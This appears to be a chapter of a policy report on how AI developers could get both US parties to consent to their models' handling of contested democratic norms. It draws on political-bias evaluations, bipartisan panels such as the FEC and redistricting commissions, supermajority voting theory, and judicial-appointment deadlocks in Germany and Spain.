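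Milli and colleagues suggest taking topics into account, and PARETO avoids the problem by comparing only answers on the same issue. A developer could likewise pick the best text on redistricting, the best on court seats and so on. But this always produces a winner, even if one camp dislikes every text on a topic. Maximum equal approval has the same weakness because it picks the best available answer without requiring a minimum level of approval. For norms, a developer should set a minimum, such as active approval from more than half of each camp, and accept that some topics will end in deadlock.

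Whoever writes the candidate answers could also skew the outcome of this procedure, for example by leaving out the strongest rival to an answer they favour. Letting each camp submit its own candidates would help here too.

### The developers' own tests

Developers test their models for political bias, but they mostly use an AI as the judge. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from charged liberal to charged conservative. A GPT-5 model grades the answers for faults such as presenting political opinions as the answering model's own, covering one side more fully or refusing without good reason. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. Bias was greatest on emotionally charged questions, especially liberal ones. PARETO's participants also rated answers to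 charged questions lower.

OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposing sides. A Claude model judges whether both requests in a pair got equally good help. In the 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. By September 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. It also refused 2.1% of the political requests, down from 5.1% for Mythos 5.

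AI judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the pairs of answers, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

Outside testers can get very different results from OpenAI's. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reported the Washington Post's finding that the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question, while Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. This need not contradict OpenAI's results, because the two tests used different questions and definitions of bias. Neither test measured how liberals and conservatives rate the answers, but PARETO did. Conservatives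 rated GPT's default answers 0.60, lower than liberals did but well above the 0.47 they gave an openly liberal answer.

The answer raters approve may also differ from the one users get on their own accounts. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers had 160 users ask their own ChatGPT accounts the same questions just before the midterms, with its memory of past conversations on and off. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. The shift is small and the analysis is preliminary, but a test on fresh accounts would miss it.

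These tests matter commercially because the White House ordered in July 2025 that AI for government contractors be "ideologically neutral", and Fortune (2025) described complaints of bias as a business risk for the whole industry. A developer that sells to the government has a reason to prefer the governing party's idea of neutrality. A published survey of both camps would at least make that preference easier to detect.

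### From answers to actions

A written answer can present each side, but an agent has to act or decline. Models that balance their answers may still strongly favor one side when they have to choose. In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. But Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a test in which the design studio Convovo ordered models to name one candidate without hedging. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92%. OpenAI replied that the test used its developer interface and does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

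None of PARETO's 20 issues is a dispute about a democratic norm. The closest is whether to replace the Electoral College, which is a written rule rather than a norm.

The mathematics is also less helpful for actions, because wording can change by small steps but an agent may have only a few options. Suppose a Republican legislative aide asks an agent for a new map. Republicans score drawing it at 0.70 and refusing at 0.30, and Democrats do the reverse. Both actions are on the frontier and have the same gap, so the method cannot choose between them. The developer would have to look for a compromise. For example, the agent could draw the map but attach an estimate of the seats each party would gain, or it could supply a second map drawn without party data. Nobody knows whether either camp would accept these compromises.

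In the second test case, a senator's office wants speeches for a bill that adds Supreme Court seats, so a balanced text would be useless to it. PARETO measured how much people liked reading a one-sided answer, not whether they would let an AI write one for an opponent. Anthropic's paired requests come closer to this case because they test whether the model would help the other party equally well. But a model that gave both parties equally good help with packing the court would get a perfect score for even-handedness while helping each break the norm against court packing.

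The developers' tests are even less useful for the third case. Anthropic has a separate test with 300 election requests that break its usage policy and 300 that do not. Mythos 5.1 handled 99.67% of the violating requests safely and refused none of the others. But Anthropic decided beforehand which requests were harmful, and the parties disagree about whether a county board member's request for a motion to postpone certification is harmful.

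A new study should therefore show people requests and actions instead of essays. In the county board case, participants might compare an agent that prepares all the papers, one that leaves unproven allegations out of the public statement, one that prepares only the demand for records, and one that refuses. The researchers should randomize which party makes the request.

Results on democratic norms should be reported by party as well as by opinion on the practice in question, because norms need the consent of both parties. PARETO divides people only by their position on each issue, which makes sense for policy because most participants held a mix of liberal and conservative positions.

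Such a study would be cheap. Three test cases, each with four actions and requests from either party, make 24 versions. Having 200 Republicans and 200 Democrats judge each version would take 9,600 judgements, or four from each of 2,400 people. At $3 per person, the rate for PARETO's later participants, this would cost $7,200 before the survey site's fees. The researchers could afford to run the study twice, once in a quiet month and once shortly before an election, to check whether approval lasts.

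## What happens when rival parties share a review panel?

Surveys can show which rules and answers each camp approves, but somebody has to apply the rules to cases the surveys didn't cover. A standing review panel with seats divided between rival parties could do this. American governments have used such panels for decades to police campaign money, run elections and draw districts, so their failures are well documented.

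### The design choices

How members are appointed probably matters most. If party leaders choose them, the parties are likely to stand by whatever the panel agrees to, but the members are likely to do what the leaders want. Members drawn by lot from volunteers are freer to compromise, but party leaders can more easily disown the result.

Rules on party balance usually limit how many seats one party can hold without guaranteeing any party a minimum. A law that limits each party to three of six seats, for example, does not require anyone to fill the other three. Some panels also reserve seats for people from neither party.

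On an evenly split panel, even a bare majority needs at least one vote from each side, and stricter rules require more. Most of these panels have no tie-breaker, so a tied motion fails. If a neutral member is added with a casting vote, that person decides every dispute that matters. In New Jersey in 2021, the tie-breaker on the congressional redistricting commission chose the Democrats' map and gave as the reason that the Republicans' map had won ten years earlier.

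The power to dismiss members can undo all the other choices made in designing a panel. In 2011, Arizona's Republican governor and state Senate removed the independent chair of the redistricting commission, whose vote could break ties between the parties. The state's supreme court reinstated her about two weeks later.

The table compares five American panels. The blocking minority is the smallest group of voters that can stop a decision under a given rule.

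| Panel | Seats | Who chooses the members | Fewest votes needed from each major party | Blocking minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Election Commission | 3 Democrats, 3 Republicans when full | President, with the Senate's consent | 1 of 3 | 3 of 6 |
| Wisconsin Elections Commission | 3 Democrats, 3 Republicans | Legislative leaders and the governor | 1 of 3 | 3 of 6 |
| Michigan redistricting | 4 Democrats, 4 Republicans, 5 from neither | Lot, from applicants | 2 of 4 | 3 of 13 |
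| California redistricting | 5 Democrats, 5 Republicans, 4 from neither | Lot for the first eight, who choose the other six | 3 of 5 | 2 of 14 |
| Virginia redistricting | 8 from each party's side | Party leaders, with judges picking citizens from the leaders' lists | 4 of 8 | 2 or 3 of 16, depending on the map |

### Six seats and four votes

Congress created the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in 1974, after the Watergate scandal, to enforce the rules on money in federal campaigns. At first the president, House leaders and Senate leaders each appointed two of its six commissioners. The Supreme Court struck down that arrangement in Buckley v. Valeo (1976). Since then the president has appointed all six, though congressional leaders apparently still influence the choice (Garrett 2025, *Federal Election Commission*).

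The commission needs four votes to open an investigation, and four votes again at each later stage, such as settling a case or suing. *Dysfunction and Deadlock* (Ravel, 2017), written by a Democratic commissioner, uses the agency's own voting records to show how much harder it had become to get those votes.

| FEC enforcement cases closed in the year | 2006 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on substance that deadlocked | 2.9% | 30% |
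| Cases with at least one deadlocked vote | 4.2% | 37.5% |
| Cases that closed because of a deadlock | 0% | 12.5% |
| Civil penalties | over $5.5 million | $595,425 |

Three Republican commissioners, Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor, later gave Congress figures on a different basis. In *Supplemental Responses*, they counted 451 cases that the commission discussed in closed session after April 2019 and had closed by May 2023. At least one vote split in 64% of these cases, and every vote on substance split in 14%. The share with at least one split vote fell from 85% in the last nine months of 2019 to 60% in 2022.

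They argued that even these figures overstate the deadlock. Commissioners often propose motions they expect to lose in order to put a position on record, and the easiest cases never reach a meeting. Including 168 cases that the commission settled without a meeting lowers the two shares to 47% and 10%. By either party's count, roughly one case in ten ended with no agreement on substance.

Those may be the cases that matter most. Ravel lists a complaint that a coal company pressured employees to donate to Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign. The agency's nonpartisan lawyers recommended an investigation, but three commissioners blocked it. She also objects to a Republican claim that 86% of votes in 2016 were bipartisan, because the count included approving minutes and setting staff salaries. A panel on AI should define deadlock before its first vote, or each party will later choose the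 definition that suits it.

Some commissioners think Congress intended deadlock. Lee Goodman, a Republican, told the New York Times that Congress "set this place up to gridlock". They have a good argument, because a regulator that one party controls could investigate only the other party's campaigns. But deadlock also favors commissioners who want less enforcement. A tied vote lets the accused campaign go unpunished, so they can block enforcement by voting no together.

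Interpreting a norm is more like writing a rule than accusing somebody. *Roiled in Partisan Deadlock, Federal Election Commission Is Failing*, by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants stricter enforcement, gives yearly counts of the FEC's votes on proposed rules. They add up to 17 split votes out of 122 in 2003–2008 (14%) and 29 out of 120 in 2009–2018 (24%). Most of these votes therefore succeeded, although commissioners may not have proposed rules that were sure to fail.

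### An empty commission

Requiring a minimum number of votes also lets whoever controls appointments shut a panel down. In January 2025, one Republican member of the Federal Election Commission (FEC) left to work for the vice president, and President Trump dismissed Ellen Weintraub, the Democratic chair. A second Republican resigned in April, leaving three commissioners, too few for the quorum needed to make most decisions. A third Republican left in October. The FEC had lost its quorum three times before, but never for longer than about nine months.

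The FEC's shutdown has now lasted 19 months. NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026) reports that the agency cannot investigate, issue fines, write rules or give formal legal guidance in the meantime. In July, a Republican and a Democrat in the House asked it for help with AI chatbots, according to CBS News' *The nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026), but it had no power to make a rule in response.

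Trump nominated two Republicans to the FEC in February 2026. Democratic senators complained that the White House had done nothing about the candidate their leader had put forward (Senator Padilla's office, *Letter to President Trump re FEC Nominations*, 2026). On 1 December, a Senate committee approved both nominees on a party-line vote, and the full Senate has yet to act. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports a backlog of more than 300 cases, nearly a third of which are close to the five-year statute of limitations.

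If the Senate confirms both nominees, the commission will have two members from each party and will still need four votes, so any one commissioner could block a decision. A single resignation would close the agency again.

*Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a letter in which ten former Republican commissioners urged the Senate to confirm the pair. They defended the bipartisan design but pointed out that it prevents one-party control only when there is a bipartisan quorum.

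### State election commissions

In 2016, Wisconsin replaced a board of retired judges with a commission of three Democrats and three Republicans. Like the FEC, it has six members and needs four votes to act. In 2020, the commission tied over whether to count about 1,800 signatures on the Green Party's presidential petition, which were in dispute because the vice-presidential candidate had given two addresses. The tie left those signatures uncounted, so the party fell short of the 2,000 it needed and its candidates stayed off the ballot.

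In 2023, the three Republicans voted to reappoint Meagan Wolfe, the commission's nonpartisan administrator. The three Democrats also wanted her to stay, but they deadlocked the vote by abstaining. A reappointment would have gone to the Republican-controlled state Senate, which was likely to reject her. Without one, she could remain in the job indefinitely, and the state supreme court accepted this in 2025.

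Panels split evenly between parties can settle contentious cases, at least when they have a narrow ground for doing so. In January 2024, the four Democrats and four Republicans on Illinois's election board voted unanimously to leave Donald Trump on the primary ballot. They agreed only that the board had no authority to decide whether he had engaged in insurrection. An AI review panel might likewise agree that an agent should leave some question to a court, even if the panel's members disagree about the answer.

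### Redistricting commissions

Redistricting is a harder test, because every map costs somebody a seat. In December 2021, all 14 members of California's commission voted for its maps. Michigan's commission passed its congressional map by eight votes to five, with exactly the two Democrats and two Republicans that the rules required. (Michigan also has a fallback procedure for when no map gets enough votes.)

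Virginia's commission failed that October. It had hired separate Democratic and Republican map-drawers and could not merge their work, and several members walked out of one meeting. The state supreme court then appointed two experts, one from each party's list of nominees. The court unanimously approved the maps they drew together.

The panels' membership explains the difference better than their voting rules do. Virginia needed votes from half of each party's members, the same share as Michigan and less than California, where two people can stop a map. But half of Virginia's commissioners were sitting legislators, some of them drawing their own districts, and party leaders had nominated the rest. Michigan and California exclude current politicians, draw members by lot and have a third group that can broker a deal. Three states are too few to show which of these features mattered, but I would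 not expect a panel of party officials to agree on what an AI may do for people in their position.

Agreement also did not ensure that Michigan's maps were lawful. In 2023, federal judges ruled that the commission had relied too heavily on race in drawing 13 state legislative districts in and around Detroit, and the commission had to redraw them.

### Germany's limit on politicians

German public broadcasters answer to councils in which politicians sit beside representatives of churches, unions, charities and other groups. In 2009, ZDF's administrative council refused to extend the contract of the broadcaster's editor-in-chief, Nikolaus Brender. Christian Democratic politicians had led the opposition to him, and two states whose governments included Social Democrats or Greens later challenged ZDF's rules in the Federal Constitutional Court.

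The court ruled in 2014 that politicians, officials and others close to the state may hold at most one third of the seats in each of ZDF's supervisory bodies. They had held about 44% of the seats on the larger council. The court also said that the other members should be free of government instructions and that no member should be removed without an important reason. One judge, Andreas Paulus, dissented in part, because he wanted the broadcaster to be much more independent of the state.

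Where rival parties share an interest, the ruling treats them as a single group, which an even split of seats between them cannot do. An FEC modelled on the ruling would have two party nominees among its six members. But counting members by job title misses their party loyalties. Members of ZDF's council, including people from churches and unions, had long coordinated in two informal "circles of friends", one leaning towards each major party. Similarly, the FEC's Steven Walther called himself an independent, but he got his seat on a Democratic leader's recommendation and often voted with the Democrats.

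The German limit would protect an AI panel from collusion among the established parties, but if most members represent charities and churches, a party can reasonably say that it never agreed to the panel's decisions. Ordinary voters drawn by lot from each camp would fill the remaining seats better than interest groups would.

### Capture through dismissal

American law moved in the opposite direction from Germany's on 29 June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a reason, although a statute allowed removal only for neglect, inefficiency or misconduct. The majority reasoned that officials who use executive power must answer to the president, who answers to the voters. This is a serious argument, since a panel that nobody can dismiss may also be unaccountable.

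The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar bodies without cause. The Federal Reserve is an exception because the Court upheld its governors' protection from removal the same day.

Before the ruling, the Partnership for Public Service's *Dismantling Independence* counted 23 full-time federal boards with some rule on party balance, nine of which had no Democratic members left. Since Trump's return to office, the Senate had confirmed 12 new Republicans and no Democrats to such boards. The White House announced in March 2025 that the president would not appoint Democrats (The Washington Times, 2025).

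Lawyers now disagree about whether limits on how many seats one party can hold will survive. Bernard Sharfman and Nick Morgan argued in Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation, that the Supreme Court would let a president ignore them. Spitalnick replied on the same blog that the power to dismiss officials is different from the power to appoint them, and that the first does not settle the second.

Congress can still require a quorum or a number of votes that one party cannot reach alone, and the Congressional Research Service suggests both. The FEC already has both, so dismissals and resignations there led to paralysis instead of one-party rule. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, with weaker safeguards, shrank to a single Republican who still sets safety standards and settles cases. A panel's designers can choose whether to risk paralysis or one-party rule, but voting rules alone won't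 prevent both.

This matters for any government panel on AI. If the panel issued binding interpretations of democratic norms to private developers, it would probably be using executive power as the Court understands it, and the president could dismiss any member whose interpretation he disliked. An advisory panel might escape that rule, so a federal panel can probably have binding authority or protected members, but not both. A private panel that a developer sets up by contract can have both, but it depends on the developer.

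Officials can also lose their independence while keeping their jobs. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the small Commerce Department unit that tests new AI models. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report of plans to have three of its senior officials answer to two White House officials. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the arrangement had begun informally. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the unit had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

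CAISSI was never balanced by party, and a White House may have ordinary reasons to coordinate its agencies. But no law had to change and no vote took place. An AI panel that relied on a unit like CAISSI for technical evidence could be captured through its staff, even if every member kept their seat.

### Two models from the world of technology

Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what Facebook and Instagram may remove, is the best-known private panel of this kind. Meta put $130 million into a trust for it in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. The trustees can remove members for breaking a code of conduct but not for how they decide cases. This protects individual members quite well, though the Board as a whole still depends on Meta to renew its funding.

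The Board's members come from many countries and include a former Danish prime minister and a former American judge. They are not balanced by party, and nobody designed the Board to secure the consent of both Republicans and Democrats.

Meta must carry out its Oversight Board's ruling on a particular post unless doing so would break the law, but it only has to respond to the Board's policy advice. When Meta dropped its American fact-checkers in January 2025, it also loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the Board later criticised the company for acting hastily and outside its regular procedure. An interpretation of a democratic norm is much closer to a policy than to a ruling on one post, so an AI developer that copied this arrangement could decline to follow the panel's most important decisions.

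In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026), Zoë Baird, a former Commerce Department adviser, calls on Congress to create a bipartisan commission of legislators, former officials, companies, public interest groups and independent experts, with a first report after six months. It would advise on the government's role, developers' duties, information sharing and agreements with other countries. She models it on the commissions that followed the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001. A temporary commission could recommend a standing panel but cannot do that panel's work, because disputes about norms will keep arising after it has reported.

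### A panel for norm interpretations

For an AI panel, I would start from California's design rather than the FEC's. Members would be drawn by lot from each party's voters and from people in neither party, and a text would need a majority of each group to pass. Party officials could comment on drafts and, like legislative leaders in California, strike a few names from the pool, but they could not fill seats. Removing a member should require proof of misconduct and votes from every group. The panel's money should come from a trust that the developer has funded several years in advance.

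The panel should rule on classes of requests, because ruling on individual requests would be too slow. A few members from any one group should be able to force a vote, so that a developer cannot keep a subject such as redistricting off the agenda. Some of those votes will fail, but everyone will know that the panel considered the subject.

Published reasons would help developers train a model on cases that the text does not mention, but they need care after a tie. When the FEC deadlocks and somebody challenges the dismissal in court, judges treat the reasons of the commissioners who blocked the case as the agency's own. This lets one party's lawyers shape the law without a fourth vote. After a tie, an AI developer should publish both sides' reasons but not train its model on either.

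The Oversight Board publishes dissenting views without names. A norm panel could do the same and report only how many members from each party voted for the text. Each party could then check that its side had consented, but its leaders would find it harder to punish individual members.

A deadline stops one side from delaying indefinitely, but it does not produce agreement by itself. Virginia's commission missed its deadline. The panel should settle its rules on certification well before an election, while neither party knows who will lose.

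A developer could bind itself by contract to add every interpretation the panel approves to its model specification within, say, 60 days, unless doing so would break the law or create a serious safety risk. It should have to publish its reasons for any refusal. The contract should also give the panel access to test results, since a model may not follow the new text. For example, if the panel decided that an agent may draft a bill adding Supreme Court seats but not write the campaign for it, members would need to see what the agent does when a senator's office asks for both, and whether its response changes with the senator's party.

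## What does a supermajority requirement secure, and at what price?

A supermajority rule is simpler than requiring a majority from each party, because the panel can count all the votes together without first sorting its members into camps. Whether a high threshold forces rival camps to agree depends on how many votes each camp holds.

### Counting the votes

Let N be the number of votes, q the threshold and n_A the votes of the largest camp. If that whole camp supports a text, the number of votes it still needs from outside is:

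⌈qN⌉ − n_A

The brackets mean that the result is rounded up to a whole number. The blocking minority is N − ⌈qN⌉ + 1.

Suppose camp A has 52 of 100 delegates, camp B has 44, and the other four belong to neither. Under a two-thirds requirement, a text needs 67 votes, so A needs 15 from outside the camp. Even if all four unaligned delegates vote for the text, 11 votes must come from B. Any 34 delegates can block a text, so B can do so alone.

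Those 11 votes are only a quarter of B, though, so a text could pass while the rest of the camp opposed it. If A grows to 67 delegates, it can pass a text alone. B can lose its protection before then if the unaligned delegates side with A. With 60 delegates for A, 32 for B and eight appointed by an AI developer, A and the appointees would have 68 votes and could pass a text without B.

Some redistricting commissions use a double majority, which requires a majority within each camp. In the original example, that means 27 of A's 52 delegates and 23 of B's 44. A double majority and a supermajority requirement can give opposite results.

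| Votes for the text from A, B and others | Total | Two thirds of all delegates | Majority in each camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52, 11 and 4 | 67 | Passes | Fails |
| 27, 23 and 0 | 50 | Fails | Passes |
| 40, 28 and 2 | 70 | Passes | Passes |

The text in the second row passes a double majority with the support of only half the delegates, so a sensible version of the rule would also require an overall majority. The double majority is still the better rule for settling disputes between parties, because A gains nothing by growing. But it makes a text easier to block, since 22 of B's delegates are enough.

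It also gives A's supporters a reason to pose as members of B. If ten of A's delegates switched their registration, B would have 54 members on paper and would need 28 votes. The newcomers would supply ten of those, so A would need only 18 genuine members of B instead of 23.

### The cost of being outvoted and the cost of deciding

The standard theory of voting thresholds comes from *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, reproduced on Econlib, they ask which voting rule a rational person would choose before knowing what the group will vote on.

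That person faces two burdens. The first is the expected harm from decisions that other people make against their wishes. It falls as more people have to agree, and it is zero under unanimity because anyone can veto anything. The second is the effort of reaching a decision. It rises as more people have to agree, and rises steeply near unanimity, where each voter can hold out for a better deal because no other vote can replace theirs. The best rule makes the total burden as small as possible.

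The numbers in this example are invented.

| Votes needed out of 100 | Cost of being outvoted | Cost of deciding | Total | Total if being outvoted costs half as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 40 | 5 | 45 | 25 |
| 60 | 28 | 8 | 36 | 22 |
| 67 | 20 | 14 | 34 | 24 |
| 90 | 5 | 45 | 50 | 47.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A two-thirds threshold is best when being outvoted does great harm, and three fifths is best when it does half as much. A threshold of 51 percent has no special status in the theory. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to want stricter rules for decisions that could hurt them badly, such as those that take away property. This suggests setting a high threshold for a model specification's passages on contested elections.

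Econlib's *The Rule of Unanimity* argues that a rational person would always choose unanimity if reaching a decision took almost no time or effort. A developer can collect thousands of votes online quite cheaply, but this makes it hardly any easier to bargain with a party that is willing to hold out.

Buchanan and Tullock also warned that their theory has little relevance to a society with sharp, predictable divisions in which one side starts with a clear advantage. American parties are very predictable coalitions, but they take turns in power, so neither can be sure whether a rule will help or hurt it in ten years. That is a reason to choose the threshold long before anyone knows which dispute it will decide.

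### The advantage of liking things as they are

A supermajority rule treats voters equally but favors the status quo. Under a two-thirds rule, if 66 of 100 delegates want to change a text and 34 do not, the text stays as it is.

The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that simple majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that gives a result for every pattern of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets one changed vote break a tie. Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, extend this to minority vetoes. They prove that a rule can have any two of these properties, but not all three: it gives minorities a veto, it treats both options alike, and it avoids ties except when the votes are equal.

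A supermajority requirement makes it harder to change existing arrangements, which a minority may need to do. The law professor Adrian Vermeule discusses this objection in The New Republic's *The Filibuster Does Not Protect Minority Interests*, crediting it to Anthony McGann and other critics. Among 100 voters, a mistreated group of ten needs 41 allies to change the rules by simple majority, but 57 if the change requires two thirds.

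In *Counting the Many*, Schwartzberg also objects on principle, arguing that a rule that gives some people's judgements more weight than others' fails to treat citizens with equal respect. One of her examples is British Columbia's 2005 referendum on a new voting system that a citizens' assembly had proposed. The proposal won a majority in 77 of 79 districts and 57.7% of the vote across the province, but it failed because the government had required 60%. Schwartzberg accepts a supermajority requirement where there is good reason to make one error less likely than another, as when a jury decides whether to convict.

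Defenders of supermajorities think such reasons are common. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* compares supermajority rules to those of a person prone to overeating, who sensibly makes it harder to say yes to food than to say no. Posner, in *Melissa Schwartzberg’s Counting the Many*, points out that Schwartzberg's own alternative, which includes majority votes separated by a period of time, also favours existing arrangements.

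Giving each camp a veto suits democratic norms, but it would also protect whatever text is already in the specification, which the developer probably wrote alone. Rappaport and McGinnis (2003) argue in *Symmetric Entrenchment* that a rule should generally need a supermajority to repeal only if it needed one to enact. By that standard, OpenAI or Anthropic should require a two-thirds vote to change a passage on democratic norms only once the passage itself has won a two-thirds vote.

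Gilbert (2017) argues in *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* that a high threshold also makes the changes that pass smaller, because only modest departures from the existing text can win enough votes. For example, if the existing text told an agent to refuse all help with delaying certification, the camps might agree only to let it draft a demand for records.

### Eleven weeks in Berlin

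The two chambers of Germany's parliament take turns electing judges to the Federal Constitutional Court for 12-year terms. In the Bundestag, the lower chamber, a candidate needs two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members, according to a Reuters report carried by the American radio station WDEZ.

If all 630 members vote, a two-thirds majority is 420. After the February 2025 election, the governing parties, the conservative CDU/CSU and the centre-left SPD, had 328 seats. The Greens' 85 seats brought the total to 413, seven short. The other parties refuse to work with the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), which had won 152 seats, so reaching 420 required votes from the Left party, which held only a tenth of the seats. Adnkronos' *Germany, majority divided on appointment of constitutional judges, vote postponed* reports that the conservatives were reluctant to negotiate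 with the Left. Their candidate did not want to depend on AfD votes.

The Bundestag was due to elect three judges on 11 July 2025. A committee had already approved all three candidates, but many conservative members refused to support Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf, a law professor nominated by the SPD. OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, says they objected mainly to her views on liberalising abortion law. A plagiarism accusation against her had also surfaced the day before. The conservatives were ready to abstain, which would have left her well short of the required two-thirds majority. The Bundestag postponed all three elections.

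The resistance came from inside the governing coalition, but DW's *How far-right social media impacted Germany's highest court* (2025) reports that researchers blamed a far-right online campaign that had portrayed her as an extremist.

Brosius-Gersdorf withdrew, and the SPD nominated Sigrid Emmenegger, a judge, in her place. On 25 September, the Bundestag elected Emmenegger with 446 votes, the SPD's other candidate, Ann-Katrin Kaufhold, with 440, and the conservatives' Günter Spinner with 424. osna.fm's *German Parliament Elects Three New Constitutional Court Judges* also gives the votes against and the abstentions, which bring the total to 613 for each candidate, so the threshold was 409. Abstentions counted towards the total, so they had the same effect as votes against.

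Spinner won with 15 votes more than he needed. Particle.news' *Bundestag Elects Three Constitutional Court Judges After Summer Standoff* points out that because the ballot was secret, nobody knows how many AfD members voted for him. The result therefore proves that he had two thirds of the votes, but not which parties consented.

The SPD gave up its candidate but kept the right to fill the seat, and the conservatives got their own candidate. The parties had divided the nominations, and the two-thirds rule let each reject a candidate it strongly disliked. This probably favours candidates with few public opinions on divisive subjects, who are not necessarily moderates. In October 2026 the German government said that the rules had proved their worth and that it saw no need to change them, according to the Bundestag's *Keine Änderung bei Verfassungsrichterwahl geplant* (2026).

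### Five and a half years in Madrid

Spain's General Council of the Judiciary appoints the country's senior judges. Its 20 members serve five-year terms, and both chambers of parliament must approve new members by a three-fifths majority. The council's term expired in December 2018, a few months after the conservative Popular Party (PP) lost power to the Socialists.

Conservatives had a majority on the old council, and the PP tried to keep it, according to Nordot's *Spain's socialists and conservatives end dispute over judicial posts*. Delay suited the PP because the old members stayed in office until parliament replaced them, as International IDEA's *Agreement reached to renew judicial service commission, ending five-year stalemate* (2024) explains. The PP also argued on principle that judges should have more say in choosing the council's judicial members, and the European Commission had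 recommended reforming how those members were appointed. The courts suffered during the delay, with 26 of the Supreme Court's 79 posts vacant by June 2024, The Irish Times (2024) reported.

Pressure had built up from several directions by then. The European Commission had agreed in January to mediate. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez had threatened to replace the three-fifths requirement with an absolute majority, which would have let the Socialists do without the PP (Catalan News, *Socialists and PP agree to renew Spain's top judicial body*). On 21 June, the Council of Europe's anti-corruption body adopted a harsh report on the delay, and the deal came four days later. Ara's *The harsh setback for Europe that led to a PP-PSOE agreement* (2025) treats the report as the reason for the deal, but the timing alone can't show which pressure mattered most.

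The two parties took ten seats each. Together they had enough votes in both chambers, so the smaller parties had no say. The council's acting president welcomed the deal but called it "an agreement between two very politicised political forces".

Some of the terms did limit what the parties could do with their seats. According to The Diplomat in Spain, they agreed not to appoint current or former politicians, and 16 of the 20 members had to come from careers as judges or prosecutors. The new council also needs a three-fifths majority for its important decisions. Choosing its president takes 12 of the 20 votes, according to The Corner's *Government and opposition reach agreement on renewal of General Council of the Judiciary*, so ten members from one side must persuade at least two from the other.

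In parliament, the three-fifths rule led the parties to divide the seats. It may have done more to encourage compromise inside the council. After weeks of stalemate, the members chose Isabel Perelló as president in September 2024, although she was neither side's first choice.

Germany's deadlock lasted 11 weeks and Spain's lasted more than five years. One likely reason is that Germany's governing parties needed each other for everything else they wanted to do, whereas Spain's main opposition party gained from waiting, but two cases are too few to establish the cause.

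### Which changes need sign-off?

These cases apply only partly to AI, because parliaments were choosing people, such as judges. The camps can rewrite an interpretation of a norm until enough of them accept it, which they can't do with a candidate, so deadlock should be less likely.

Parties could still trade one passage for another. Republicans might accept one on adding Supreme Court seats in return for one they want on certifying elections. Separate votes would not prevent such trades, since the Bundestag planned to vote on three judges separately and a dispute over one still delayed all three.

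Each interpretation could be published with a dozen worked examples, and an edit would need the delegates' sign-off only if it changed what the agent should do in at least one of them. Allowing the agent to write a board member's public statement would need sign-off, for example, but updating a certification deadline after a state had amended its law would not. This test is better than requiring sign-off for every edit, which would waste the delegates' time, or letting the developer decide which edits matter, which would give the developer back much of an arbiter's power.

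Delegates should be able to challenge the developer's claim that a change is minor. *Submajority Rules* (Vermeule 2005) examines rules that let a minority force an action rather than block one. In the US Congress, for example, a fifth of the members present in either house can demand a recorded vote. Similarly, a fifth of either camp could be allowed to demand a recorded vote on an edit to the specification.

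### Loosening and tightening a limit

A developer may want to make it easier to tighten a limit on its AI than to loosen it. The reasoning is similar to the case for protecting defendants, because helping with an abuse may do lasting harm, while a user the AI refuses can often do the work another way. This approach makes sense for a ban on sending voters to the wrong polling place, since neither party will openly defend misdirecting voters.

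Making limits easier to tighten than to loosen makes much less sense where the parties disagree about the norm, because a refusal also helps one side. Suppose that tightening a limit took 51 of 100 delegates and loosening it took 67. Camp A, with 52 delegates, could make the agent refuse all help with postponing certification shortly before an election that A expected to win. If Camp B later had 52 delegates, it would need 15 votes from outside the camp to undo this. Each camp could add refusals while it had the majority, and the refusals would accumulate.

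People would also argue about what counts as tightening. In the certification case, an agent that helps but leaves unproven allegations out of the statement is more restricted than one that prepares everything and less restricted than one that refuses. Whether a rule requiring this is tighter or looser therefore depends on the text it replaces. Using the same threshold for tightening and loosening avoids the argument.

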